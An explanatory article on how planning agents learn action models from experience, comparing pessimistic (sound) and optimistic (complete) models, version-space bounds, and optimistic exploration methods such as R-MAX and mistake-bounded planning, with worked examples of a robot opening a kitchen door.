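# Combining Pessimistic and Optimistic Learned Planning Models: Safety, Completeness and the Price of Exploration

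## Planning with a learned model and the two errors it can make

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with deciding in advance what to do. A program called a planner takes the current situation, a goal and a description of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. The description, called an action model, specifies what each action requires and what it changes, and its quality limits how well the planner can perform.

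Often nobody has written such a model, and the agent has to learn one from experience. When it has little experience, it cannot tell which of the many models that fit the evidence is right. One response is to keep both a pessimistic model, which allows only what the evidence guarantees, and an optimistic model, which allows whatever the evidence has not ruled out. Acting on the pessimistic model alone is safe but leaves many tasks unsolved. Acting on the optimistic model lets the agent solve more tasks, but some of its actions fail.

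### States, actions and plans

Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field to an effort, in about 1966, to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The robot, Shakey, could push objects and block or unblock doors. In 1971 the Stanford Research Institute developed a planner for it called STRIPS, whose notation for actions is still common. Aiello and Georgievski explain the theory using a person, a set of keys and a locked front door. A similar example is a household robot that has to get into a kitchen.

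The robot starts in a hall, beside a table with a key on it. A closed door at the far end of the hall leads to the kitchen. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, made up of four facts: where the robot is (at the table, at the door or in the kitchen), whether the key is on the table or in the robot's hand, whether the door is open or closed, and whether the hall light is on or off. One state is "robot at the table, key on the table, door closed, light on". There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. The robot cannot turn the light on or off, so the light stays the same throughout a task.

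An *action* has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it changes. The robot has five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | robot at the table, key on the table | key in hand |
| Go to the door | robot at the table | robot at the door |
| Go back to the table | robot at the door | robot at the table |
| Open the door | robot at the door, key in hand, door closed | door open |
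| Enter the kitchen | robot at the door, door open | robot in the kitchen |

A *goal* is a set of facts that should hold at the end, here just "robot in the kitchen". A *plan* is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. From the starting state above, the robot can pick up the key, go to the door, open it and enter. Each step of the plan is a *transition*, a triple of a state, an action and the next state. The table is the *true model*, the one the environment actually follows. A planner that has it will never produce a plan that opens the door without the key, or miss a way into the kitchen.

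Planners usually store actions in *lifted* form, with placeholders ("open door D with key K"), and produce *grounded* actions by filling in specific objects ("open the kitchen door with the brass key"). The lifted form is much more compact. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million grounded versions of one lifted loading action when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. A learner that works with lifted actions can also apply what it learns about one door to every other door.

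### What the learner sees

The five rows above take a few minutes to write, but a model of a real environment is much harder to produce. Aineto and Scala, in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), call the engineering of action models complex and error-prone, and count it among the main bottlenecks in applying planning. Deng and Juba, in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (2026), point out that the difficulty grows when actions have chance outcomes. Autonomy is a further reason for an agent to learn its own model, and the agent has to plan before it finishes learning. Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, in *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (2011), compare such an agent to a driver, who may know a car's stopping distance and turning radius accurately without knowing most of what a mechanic knows.

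In the usual setting, the agent knows which facts make up a state and which actions it can attempt, but not the actions' preconditions or effects. It sees the whole state before and after each attempt and can tell whether the attempt worked. A successful attempt gives it a true transition. An attempt whose preconditions did not hold is a *failed action*. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) assume for simplicity that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, which may not hold for a physical robot.

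An agent can observe the whole state and still not know what its actions do. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) gives an example in which an agent stands in a room with a locked door and holds three keys. The state consists of one fact, whether the door is locked, and the agent has one unlocking action for each key. Only one of the three actions will work, and the agent cannot tell which by observing the state.

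The robot also learns more from a success than from a failure. If the door opens while the light is off, then the light cannot be a precondition, and neither can any other fact that was absent at that moment. Comparing the states before and after shows what the action changed. If the robot tries the door in the dark without the key and nothing happens, something it needed was missing, but the failure alone doesn't show whether that was the key, the light or both.

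What an agent can learn also depends on how it gets its transitions. An *offline* learner extracts a model from existing recordings, perhaps of a person operating the robot. An *online* learner starts with no recordings and gathers transitions by acting while it learns. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describe offline learning as the more common approach in research, but note that the learner can do nothing if the recordings lack the useful information. If the hall light was on in every recording, an offline learner cannot find out whether the light matters, whereas an online learner can go to the door in the dark and test it. But an online learner can only act in its current state, so it has to travel to the states where it can learn something new, using a model that may be wrong. It may be unable to reach some of those states, and some actions cannot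 be undone.

### Allowing too much and forbidding too much

A learned model can be wrong about an action in two ways. It may treat the action as applicable in a state where it is not. The planner then produces an inapplicable plan, such as one that requires a robot to open a door that won't open. The model may also treat the action as inapplicable in a state where it would have worked. The planner may then find no plan for a task that the robot could have completed.

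Mordoch, Juba and Stern (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models*, call the two errors the safety risk and the completeness risk. The safety risk also includes plans that run to the end but miss the goal because the model has an action's effects wrong. Mehta and colleagues use the terms inclusion and exclusion mistakes, and they count both a plan that does not work and a report of failure when a working plan exists as planning mistakes. Other researchers use classification terms. When Aineto and Scala test a learned model on held-out transitions, accepting an action that failed lowers its precision, and rejecting one that succeeded lowers its recall.

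With little data, a single model can hardly avoid both errors except by luck. Suppose the robot has opened the door once, when it was at the door, it held the key, the door was closed and the light was on. Each of these four facts may be a precondition or a coincidence, so the one success fits 2⁴ = 16 sets of preconditions, from the empty set to all four facts.

The robot now faces two new situations. In the first, it stands at the closed door with the key, but the light is off. Eight of the 16 candidates require the light and forbid the action, and the other eight allow it. In the second, the light is on but the key is still on the table, and the candidates again split eight against eight. The action should be allowed in the first situation and forbidden in the second, and only the four candidates that include the key and leave out the light get both right. A person would choose one of these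 four because people know about keys, but the robot has only one observation, which doesn't distinguish the key's role from the light's. A model that requires every fact in that observation will forbid the action in both situations, so the robot will miss a task it could have done. A model that requires nothing will allow the action in both, so the robot will try the door without the key and fail.

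One success in the dark would show that the light is not required, and one failure without the key, with everything else as it was in the earlier success, would show that the key is. Until then, the agent must risk either allowing an action that will fail or forbidding one that would work. If it wrongly allows an action, it finds out as soon as it tries and can correct its model, but if it wrongly forbids one, it never tries it and so never produces evidence of the mistake. Mehta and colleagues therefore argue that an agent without a teacher should err only on the side of allowing too much. This argument is sound for an agent that learns solely from its own plans, but it is much weaker when someone else supplies demonstrations, because a single recording of the door being opened in the dark would lift the prohibition at no risk to the robot.

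The argument also omits the consequences of failure. A failed action in a simulator wastes only a little time, but Mordoch, Juba and Stern have mission-critical uses in mind, where trial and error is not an option. They conclude that the weight of each risk depends on the application.

### Two extremes, and the case for holding both

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, developed the cautious extreme, now known as safe action model learning. One of their motivating cases is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and cannot replan after a step goes wrong. The learner receives only recordings of plans that succeeded, with every state fully visible. For each action, it keeps as preconditions all the facts that held every time the action was performed, and as effects only the changes it has seen. An ordinary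 planner then uses this model, and any plan it finds is certain to succeed, provided the environment fits the assumed form of action model. However, it may find no plan where one exists. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there and takes it to C. The model learned from this trip allows the drive from A to B only when the package is at B, although the package's location doesn't affect whether the truck can move. A second recorded trip removes this unnecessary condition. With no recordings, the model contains no actions and solves nothing. Stern and Juba also proved a bound on how many recordings are enough to solve most problems of the kind recorded.

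At the opposite extreme, the agent tries whatever it has not ruled out. In Mehta and colleagues' method, the learner starts with the most permissive model available, plans with it, and follows the plan until the result of a step differs from the prediction. It then removes the false prediction and plans again. Early plans can be absurd. Before it has any experience, the robot cannot rule out that picking up the key will put it in the kitchen, so it can accept a one-step plan to get there by picking up the key. But the agent never overlooks a task it could do, because the plans its model allows always include one that works. Stern and Juba attribute the contrast to different goals. Earlier work by Walsh and Littman (2008) made optimistic assumptions to expose errors in the model and could tolerate some failed interactions, whereas Stern and Juba wanted the plan to succeed the first time.

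An agent can use both models, since it can learn them from the same record of successes and failures. In the door example, the pessimistic model allows the robot to open the door only when all four facts are as they were before. The optimistic model also allows it in many other cases, such as when the hall is dark or the key is missing. The agent can rely on an action that both models allow, and it has no reason to try one that even the optimistic model forbids. When only the optimistic model allows an action, the agent could fail, but it could also learn more about when the action works.

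Recent systems keep both models. NOAM (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues) maintains a safe and an optimistic model as it acts in environments whose states include numbers as well as true-or-false facts. Aineto and Scala (2026), in *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees*, derive a conservative and an optimistic approximation of the true model at every stage of learning. Having both models still leaves the question of how an agent can use them, and at what risk. Suppose a robot is standing in a dark hall in front of a closed door, with the key in its hand. It finds no plan with the safe model, and the plan it finds with the optimistic model may fail. It could try the door, look for a safer way to test it, or use the optimistic model only to check whether the kitchen might be reachable.

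## The pessimistic and optimistic models as bounds on the true one

To use its two models sensibly, the robot in the dark hall must know what each one guarantees. A plan from the pessimistic model should never fail, and if even the optimistic model has no plan, there should be no way into the kitchen. Aineto and Scala worked out when both guarantees hold. They treat a model as the set of transitions it allows, and compare that set with the transitions possible in the environment.

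### Soundness and completeness

Let T(M) be the set of transitions that a model M allows, and let M* be the true model. M is *sound* if T(M) ⊆ T(M*), meaning everything it allows can happen, and *complete* if T(M) ⊇ T(M*), meaning it allows everything that can happen. Because a transition includes the next state, these definitions cover effects as well as preconditions. Suppose a model correctly allows the robot to open the door in a dark hall but wrongly predicts that the light will come on. The model is unsound because it allows a transition that never occurs. If it allows no other outcome, it is also incomplete because it omits the real one.

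The two properties carry over from single transitions to whole plans. Suppose a planner finds a plan with a sound model M. Each step is a transition in T(M), so it is also in T(M*). In the environments considered here, an action taken in a given state has only one outcome, so at every step the robot reaches exactly the state that the planner predicted, and at the end it reaches the goal. Now take any plan that works in the environment. Each of its steps is a transition in T(M*), so a complete model allows the whole plan too. If Π(M) stands for the set of plans that solve a task according to M, then

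Π(sound model) ⊆ Π(true model) ⊆ Π(complete model).

Stern and Juba's safe models guarantee the first inclusion. The second means that if a complete model has no plan for a task, the task is impossible.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A model that forbids every action is sound, as Aineto and Scala point out, and one that allows every transition is complete. An agent needs the largest sound set of transitions and the smallest complete set that it can justify from its evidence.

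*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) also uses the words "sound" and "complete", but for test results. For a set of test states, it compares the states that an action can lead to under the learned model with those under the true one. It counts the learned model as sound if precision is perfect and as complete if recall is perfect. This check requires the true model, whereas the guarantees in this section hold while the agent is still learning, when nobody has the true model.

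### The version space and its boundaries

An agent can guarantee soundness without knowing the true model because it knows the true model fits everything it has seen. The set of all models that fit the observations is called the *version space*, an idea Tom Mitchell published in 1982 as a general account of learning from examples. As observations arrive, the agent discards the models that contradict them, so it never discards the true model.

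Any surviving model could be the true one. The best sound model therefore allows exactly the transitions that all the surviving models allow, which is their intersection. The best complete model allows every transition that at least one of them allows, which is their union. Aineto and Scala prove that both are optimal. A model that allows a transition outside the intersection could be unsound, because at least one surviving model forbids that transition, and a model that leaves out a transition in the union could be incomplete, because at least one surviving model allows it.

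The version space is usually too large to list. If 20 facts might each be a precondition of an action, there are 2²⁰ candidate sets of preconditions, over a million, for that action alone. A candidate that requires more facts is stricter, because it allows the action in fewer states. Aineto and Scala's algorithm, VSLAM, stores only the strictest candidate that fits the evidence, called the *lower boundary*, and the most lenient ones that do, called the *upper boundary*. Any set of facts between the two boundaries also fits the evidence.

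Before the agent has seen anything, the strictest candidate requires every fact to be both true and false, so it allows the action nowhere. The most lenient candidate requires nothing and allows the action everywhere. Let P be the strictest candidate, and let s be the set of facts that held when the agent attempted the action. VSLAM updates the boundaries as follows:

- After a success, P becomes P ∩ s. The action has just worked without the facts that VSLAM removes, so they cannot be preconditions. For the same reason, VSLAM deletes any lenient candidate that requires a fact outside s.
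- After a failure, P stays as it is. A lenient candidate that would have allowed the attempt is too lenient, so VSLAM replaces it with stricter versions, each of which adds one fact that was missing from s. VSLAM takes these facts from P, because successes have already cleared all the others.

VSLAM bounds an action's effects in a similar way. Any fact that changed when the action succeeded must be an effect. An effect must hold after every success, so a fact that was false after even one success cannot be an effect. Failed attempts provide no information about effects.

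### A door with four possible preconditions

A different door from the one in the hall opens whenever it is unlocked and the robot is near it, but the robot doesn't know this. It considers four facts as possible preconditions: the door is unlocked, the robot is near, the light is on, and the robot's hand is empty. To keep the numbers small, we assume that a precondition can only require a fact to be true, and that the door is closed before every attempt. The four facts give 2⁴ = 16 states and 16 candidate sets of preconditions. The true set allows the action in four of the 16 states.

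The robot makes five attempts. In each one, the facts that the table does not mention were true.

| Attempt | Pessimistic model requires | States it allows | Optimistic model requires | States it allows | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with all four facts true | unlocked, near, light on, hand empty | 1 | nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Failure when locked | unlocked, near, light on, hand empty | 1 | unlocked | 8 | 8 |
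| Success with hand full | unlocked, near, light on | 2 | unlocked | 8 | 4 |
| Failure when not near | unlocked, near, light on | 2 | unlocked, near | 4 | 2 |
| Success in the dark | unlocked, near | 4 | unlocked, near | 4 | 1 |

The first success eliminates none of the 16 candidates, because all of them allow the action when all four facts hold. The second attempt fails with only the lock changed, so the door has to be unlocked. The optimistic model now forbids the action in the eight states where the door is locked. The third attempt succeeds with the robot's hand full, so the hand doesn't matter, and the pessimistic model now allows the action in two states instead of one. The fourth attempt shows that the robot has to be near, and the fifth shows that it doesn't need the light.

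After the third attempt, the pessimistic model allows two states and the optimistic model eight. The robot cannot tell whether the door would open in the six states that only the optimistic model allows. After the fifth attempt, the two models agree on every state, so the robot knows that it has found the true preconditions. A learner that keeps only the pessimistic model, such as Stern and Juba's, would arrive at the same two preconditions but could not tell whether a further success would remove one of them.

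The robot learned quickly because each attempt after the first differed from a known success in only one relevant fact. Each of these four attempts halved the number of candidates, and no strategy is guaranteed to narrow 16 candidates to one with fewer than four yes-or-no results.

### Why the optimistic model needs alternatives

Suppose instead that the second attempt had failed with the door locked and the robot far away. At least one of these must have caused the failure, but the robot can't tell which. The upper boundary then contains two candidates, one that requires only "unlocked" and one that requires only "near". Together they allow the action in the 12 states where at least one of these facts is true.

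An ordinary precondition is a list of facts that must all hold, and no such list allows exactly those 12 states. The only list that allows all of them is the empty one, but it also allows the four states that the failure has ruled out. The best complete model therefore gives an action several alternative preconditions and allows the action when any of them is met.

The optimistic model also needs alternative effects. When the door first opened, the light was on both before and after, so the robot cannot rule out that opening the door turns on the light. The same applies to the other three facts, so 2⁴ = 16 sets of effects fit that one success. The pessimistic model can use any of them, because it allows the action only where all four facts already hold, and there all 16 sets predict the same result. But the optimistic model also allows the robot to open the door in the dark, where the light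 might come on or stay off. To be complete, it has to allow both outcomes.

Aineto and Scala call such a model non-deterministic. In planning, that word usually means that chance decides the outcome, and a cautious planner looks for a plan that works for every possible outcome. Here the outcome is fixed but the agent does not yet know what it is, so the planner must be free to choose whichever possible outcome suits its plan. Suppose the robot has to open the door without waking someone asleep in the dark hall. In reality the light stays off, so the plan works. A planner that had to allow for the light coming on would reject this plan and might wrongly conclude that the task is impossible.

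This freedom makes the optimistic model more permissive than any single candidate. In the example with two alternative preconditions, a plan could open the door from far away because the door is unlocked, and later open it while it is locked because the robot is near. Each step fits one of the two lenient candidates, but no surviving candidate allows both. The best complete model can therefore allow a plan that the agent's evidence already rules out. The model is still complete, but it allows more bad plans.

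The five attempts in the table remove most of this uncertainty about effects. The successes with a full hand and in the dark showed that opening the door neither empties the hand nor turns on the light. The robot still cannot rule out that the action unlocks the door or brings the robot near it, but this no longer matters because the door must already be unlocked and the robot already near before the door can open. The pessimistic and optimistic models now allow exactly the same transitions.

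The number of alternative preconditions can grow very fast. If each of ten failures could be due to either fact in a different pair, each of the most lenient candidates takes one fact from every pair, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, discusses this problem for simple lists of required facts. The upper boundary can grow exponentially with the number of examples, but the lower boundary holds at most one candidate, which a learner can compute from the successes alone.

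*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* avoids the problem by storing the failures instead of the upper boundary. To check whether an action might work in the current state, the agent takes the facts that the pessimistic model requires and that hold in that state. If every recorded failure lacked at least one of these facts, some surviving candidate allows the action; otherwise, the action is impossible. This check takes one pass through the failures, however many lenient candidates there are. NOAM's optimistic model stores the ten pairs as ten either-or conditions, which is just as compact.

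Even with a compact record of the preconditions, planning with many possible effects can still be slow. Aineto, Scala and Copete (2026), in *ASCAL*, a software version of VSLAM, warn that the complete model can be large. They also offer a smaller optimistic model, built from the upper boundary alone. It is fast to plan with but not complete, so an agent that uses it cannot conclude that a task is impossible when it finds no plan.

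### Why failures never enlarge the pessimistic model

In the table, the pessimistic model grew only after successes. This is true whenever preconditions are lists of required facts. Let P again be the set of facts that held in every success. The true preconditions must all be in P, so the action works in any state where all of P holds. No failure can therefore contradict P, and P always remains a possible set of preconditions. This means a sound model cannot allow the action in a state that lacks any fact in P, however many failures the agent has recorded.

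Successes, on the other hand, can improve both models. If the door fails to open when it is locked and the hall is dark, either the lock or the darkness could be the cause. A later success in the dark rules out the darkness, so the optimistic model allows the action in eight states instead of 12. Successes can narrow the optimistic model only after a failure, because without one it allows the action in every state.

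Mordoch and colleagues proved that failures do not enlarge the safe model when states contain numbers either, even though a failure at one battery level and a success at another seem to show where the limit lies. They consider preconditions made up of any number of linear inequalities, such as "the battery is at least 20% charged" or "the load in kilograms is at most a tenth of the charge in per cent". Each inequality cuts the space of possible values along a straight edge or flat surface, so the region that satisfies them all is convex, meaning that if it contains two points, it contains every point on the line between them. The region where the action works must therefore contain the *convex hull* of the successes, the smallest convex region that includes them all.

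Their theorem states that this hull is the best possible safe precondition, even when the agent also knows about failures. Every state inside the hull is safe, because the true region contains the whole hull. States outside are not safe, because the hull is itself bounded by linear inequalities and so might be exactly the true precondition. No failure can rule this out, since all the failures lie outside the hull.

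Suppose a robot has climbed a ramp three times, carrying 2 kg at 40% charge, 2 kg at 80% and 10 kg at 80%. The hull is the triangle between these points. The safe model allows the robot to carry 4 kg at 60% charge, a combination it has never tried, because that point lies inside the triangle. But it does not allow 8 kg at 60%, or even 2 kg on a full battery. If the robot then fails with 10 kg at 20% charge, what the safe model allows in these three cases does not change.

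A person would be confident that a full battery is safe, because they know that more charge doesn't hurt. The robot could use similar knowledge. If it knew that the ramp had only one requirement, either a minimum or a maximum charge, then the successes at 40% and 80% and a failure at 20% would show that the requirement is a minimum. The robot could then conclude that a full battery is safe, so the failure would have helped to enlarge the pessimistic model. The theorem therefore depends on the agent treating every combination of linear inequalities as possible. In 2026, Aineto and Scala extended both bounds to linear numeric preconditions and effects.

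The same reasoning shows why a purely cautious agent never corrects its own prohibitions, the problem Mehta and colleagues raised. The pessimistic model allows an action only where all the surviving candidates agree on the result, so taking the action there cannot eliminate any of them. To enlarge the model, the agent needs to see an action succeed where the model forbids it, either in a demonstration or in an attempt that might fail.

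### How the two models compared in practice

Aineto and Scala tested both models on four standard planning domains: stacking blocks (Blocks), delivering packages by truck (Driverlog), operating a lift (Miconic) and taking images with satellites (Satellite). They used an existing planner to solve 20 random problems in each domain and recorded the steps of its plans as successes. They obtained failures by picking random actions that were not applicable in the states that the plans passed through.

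The original domains were too easy for a useful comparison, since the first two problems already contained nearly all the distinct successes. The learner works with lifted actions, so it considers only facts about the objects that an action involves. Picking up a block involves one block and four possible facts, while stacking involves two blocks and nine facts. Aineto and Scala therefore added parameters to the actions to give the learner more facts to consider. This increased the number of distinct successes by a factor of 10 to 30.

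They used half of the data for learning and half for testing, and varied how many failures the learner saw for each success. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The pessimistic model always has perfect precision but loses recall, and the optimistic model has perfect recall but loses precision.

| Domain | Successes | Failures | Failures per success in learning | F1 of a model that accepts everything |
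|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 66 | 882 | 1, 5 or 10 | 0.13 |
| Driverlog | 169 | 903 | 1, 3 or 5 | 0.27 |
| Miconic | 138 | 381 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0.42 |
| Satellite | 64 | 166 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0.44 |

In general, the optimistic model scored higher early in learning, and the pessimistic model overtook it as the number of examples grew. By domain, the pessimistic model did better in Blocks, where failures far outnumber successes, and the optimistic model did better in Miconic and Satellite, where the two are more balanced. Aineto and Scala explain that when an action has strict preconditions, and so works in few states, the true model is close to the pessimistic one.

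The paper also compares VSLAM with FAMA, an earlier method that returns a single model consistent with the data. FAMA did best in Blocks, because it assumes preconditions never require a fact to be false, which left it few candidate models. In Miconic its score went up and down as the number of examples grew, and in the other two domains it ran out of memory. VSLAM's two models never got worse with more data.

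The optimistic model's early lead comes partly from how F1 is calculated. Before any learning, the pessimistic model accepts nothing and scores zero. The optimistic model accepts everything, so it gets the score in the last column of the table if the test half has the same mix of successes and failures as the whole. It therefore starts well ahead in Miconic and Satellite, but only slightly ahead in Blocks.

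The pessimistic model's later lead may be partly due to how the failed actions were chosen. An action picked at random probably violates several preconditions at once, so many facts could explain each failure. The failures in the door example were much more informative because only one relevant fact was missing each time. Aineto and Scala suggest that an agent would learn faster if it concentrated on the cases where its two models disagree, but they did not test this. F1 also does not measure how many tasks an agent can complete, because it scores individual transitions and a single wrong step can ruin a long plan. The experiment supports keeping both models, but it does not show how well an agent would do by acting on either.

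### When the guarantees break down

These guarantees require every observation to be correct and the true model to be among the candidates. If either condition fails, the agent may discard the true model. VSLAM can sometimes detect this, because the observations may eventually rule out every candidate. An empty version space means that at least one condition has failed, but it does not show which.

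A version space can still contain candidates long after the true model has been eliminated. Suppose that after its first success the robot tries the door in the dark, its gripper slips, and it records a failure. Only the light has changed, so the robot concludes that the door can't be opened without it. Both of its models now forbid opening the door in the dark, and the optimistic model is no longer complete. A success in the dark would reveal the mistake, but the robot has no reason to try again.

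The pessimistic model can be wrong too. Suppose a door opens with either a key or a code, but the robot assumes that preconditions are a single list of facts that must all hold. It opens the door once with only the key and once with only the code. Since each was missing on one of these successful attempts, the robot concludes that it needs neither, and its supposedly safe model lets it try the door without both. The version space becomes empty only when that attempt fails.

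## Executing optimistic plans and learning from their failures

The optimistic model's plan for the robot in the dark hall is to try the door. If the door opens, the robot gets into the kitchen. If it doesn't, the model's prediction was false, and the robot can correct the model. An agent that always acts this way follows the principle of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It assumes that whatever it doesn't know will turn out well, so it either succeeds or learns something, but it may have to fail many times before it succeeds.

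### Assuming the best about the unknown

The principle of optimism under uncertainty comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses numerical rewards to learn how to act. Researchers long treated it as a rule of thumb, and a 1996 survey of the field listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques". *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) formally justified it.

R-MAX keeps an entry for every combination of state and action, and at first marks them all as unknown. It assumes that an unknown action earns the largest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where the agent keeps earning that reward. The agent computes the best policy for the next T steps under these assumptions and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough to estimate the result (one try is enough if chance plays no part), it marks the entry as known, replaces the assumption with the estimate and plans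 again.

The agent's model never underestimates an unknown reward, so the reward it predicts for the agent's chosen plan is at least what the best plan would earn in the real environment. If the agent meets no unknown entry while executing its plan, the prediction was accurate and the agent has done as well as it could. It can fall short only by trying something unknown, and then it learns. More exactly, for any α, either the agent's average reward over the T steps is within α of the optimum, or it has a probability of at least α/R of trying something unknown, where R is the largest possible reward. If R is 1, an agent that falls short by more than 0.1 has at least a 10% chance of trying something unknown in those T steps. The result holds even against an opponent, because an agent that is kept away from everything unknown still earns the reward its known entries predict.

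With high probability, the agent will therefore come close to the best possible reward within a *polynomial* number of steps, meaning the number grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states. This guarantee is useful only if there are few states, because R-MAX learns about each one separately. The kitchen robot has 24 states and five actions, so it must learn 120 entries. An environment with 20 true-or-false facts has over a million states, and the agent can't apply anything it learns from opening a door with the light on to opening it in the dark.

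### Planning with the most permissive model

Mehta and colleagues applied the same principle to action models, which do carry over from one state to another. They also reduced what the agent has to learn to an *adequate* model, which contains no false transitions and has a plan for every solvable task that its users might set. In a city, for example, it is enough to know one route to each place. The agent's optimistic model must therefore contain all the transitions of some adequate model, but it may lack other true transitions.

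In the first of their two frameworks, *mistake-bounded planning*, users set the tasks and the agent learns while it works on them:

1. The agent receives a starting state and a goal.
2. It looks for a plan with the most permissive model that fits its evidence. If there is none, it reports that the task is impossible.
3. It carries out the plan one step at a time and compares each result with the prediction.
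4. If a result differs, it abandons the plan and switches to the most permissive model that leaves out the false prediction.
5. It goes on to the next task.

Removing a false prediction never removes an adequate model, because adequate models contain no false predictions. A working plan is therefore always among those the planner could find, though the planner may choose a different plan. If the model wrongly forbade an action that every working plan needs, the planner could not find a working plan, and the agent could not discover the mistake by acting.

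Mehta and colleagues limit how many plans fail but not when the failures occur. An agent may complete a thousand familiar tasks and then fail at the first unfamiliar one. In *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning* (2011), a workshop paper on the same work, Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern accept that even a polynomial number of mistakes is not always reasonable, for example when flying real helicopters to learn how they behave. They intend the framework for cases in which mistakes have relatively minor consequences.

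### How many plans can fail

The number of failed plans stays polynomial under two conditions. First, every set of observations must have a single most permissive model that fits it, and the agent must be able to compute that model quickly. Second, the longest possible chain of revisions, from the most permissive model to the strictest, must have polynomial length. Each failed plan forces at least one revision, so the length of the chain limits the number of failures.

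Ordinary lists of preconditions do not meet the first condition, because one failure can leave several equally permissive lists, as with the door that was both locked and too far away. Mehta and colleagues prove that a finite family of models has a most permissive model, the first part of this condition, exactly when combining any two of its models gives another model in the family. A learner can satisfy this by allowing alternative preconditions, but it may then violate the second condition.

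Suppose a door has ten switches, each of which can be up or down, and opens in only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. The robot can set the switches as it likes but has never seen the door open. Each failure rules out only the setting it has just tried, so it may fail 1,023 times before it knows the right one. Mehta and colleagues compare this to guessing a password. After a single success, the robot could find out which switches matter in only ten more attempts, by starting from the setting that worked and flipping one switch at a time.

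In the opposite case, the door opens in every setting except one. An optimistic robot tries whatever setting it finds and fails at most once. A learner that refuses to predict until it is certain could refuse 1,023 times, because after each success the next setting might still be the exception. Mehta and colleagues use this case to show that such a learner is too conservative for learning action models. The two doors show that optimism can lead to more failures when fewer of the possible attempts would succeed.

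One way to avoid the password problem is to assume that each rule involves only a few variables. In this scheme a rule consists of an action, some conditions and the resulting changes, and it mentions at most k variables. The learner starts with every possible rule and deletes those that its observations contradict. Each failed plan deletes at least one rule, so there can be no more failed plans than rules. With |A| actions and n variables that each take |D| values, the number of rules is

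O(|A| · n^k · |D|^(2k)).

For 10 actions, 20 two-valued variables and k = 2, the expression inside the brackets is 10 × 20² × 2⁴ = 64,000. This is only an order of magnitude and can be exceeded. The sum from which Mehta and colleagues derive the formula gives 155,700. Raising k to 3 multiplies the 64,000 by 80, to about 5 million.

The value of k can be too small or too large. The rule for opening the kitchen door involves three variables: where the robot is, where the key is and whether the door is closed. With k = 2 the learner cannot express this rule, so it may delete every rule that opens the door and then report that the kitchen is unreachable. Mehta and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and increasing it until the model is adequate for the tasks that arise.

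### Setting its own goals

In the second framework, *planned exploration*, nobody sets tasks, and the agent chooses goals that will improve its model. It looks for states in which the model predicts two different results for the same action. For example, one rule may predict that opening the door in the dark will turn on the light, and another that the light will stay off. The agent then aims to reach the closed door, with the key, in the dark. If its plan for getting there fails, it learns from the failure. If it gets there, it tries to open the door, and the result shows that at least one of the two predictions is false.

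The agent stops when no such state remains or when it can find no plan to reach one. If the kitchen robot is in a lit hall and cannot switch the light off, it never answers the question about the dark, but it doesn't need to. If the agent can always return to where it has been, it finishes after a polynomial number of planning attempts with a model that is adequate for every state it can reach. This guarantee is stronger than the first framework's because the agent makes no further mistakes after it finishes.

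To design its experiments, the agent looks for pairs of rules that can apply in the same state but predict different results. The number of pairs for each action is polynomial but can still be very large. It is of the order of n^(2k) · |D|^(4k), which is about 41 million with 20 two-valued variables and k = 2. Mehta and colleagues proved these results but did not test the methods experimentally.

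### Optimistic models as guides for reinforcement learning

Experiments came later, in *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates* (Sreedharan and Katz, 2023), which considered agents that receive no reward until they reach a goal. Such an agent cannot tell whether it is getting closer, so it may wander for a very long time.

In their method, actions in the first model have no preconditions and make every fact true, so any single action appears to reach the goal. When an action succeeds, the learner removes from its predicted effects every fact that was false afterwards, and records any facts that the action made false. When an action fails, the learner replaces the preconditions that allowed it with stricter alternatives, each adding one missing fact, much as VSLAM does. The agent requests ten plans at a time from a *diverse planner*, which returns plans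 that differ in the actions they use. The agent tries these plans from the initial state, which a simulator can always restore. An ordinary reinforcement learner can then start from the first plan that works and look for a better one.

Sreedharan and Katz prove that the method always stops and finds a way to the goal if there is one, as long as the planner finds a plan whenever the model contains one. They give no polynomial bound, and in the worst case the agent tries every possible plan.

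The experiments compared two versions of the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that here explores largely at random. The first version learns about each grounded action separately. In the second, a person tells the agent which actions are of the same kind and which objects they involve, so that what it learns by picking up a red block also applies to a green one. Each method had 10 minutes per problem, or 30 in Minigrid-PARL, a grid world with rooms and keys. The table shows in how many problems each method reached the goal.

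| Domain | Problems | Q-learning | Optimistic, grounded | Optimistic, lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Elevator | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gripper | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Minigrid-PARL | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lifted version reached the goal in 16 of the 17 problems and R-MAX in none, but optimism alone does not explain the lifted version's success. Q-learning and the grounded version solved the same four problems, and the grounded version took more steps in three of them. In the first Blocks problem, for example, Q-learning took about 9,200 steps on average, the grounded version 19,300 and the lifted version 592. Optimistic plans seem to help mainly when each failure corrects the model for many actions at once.

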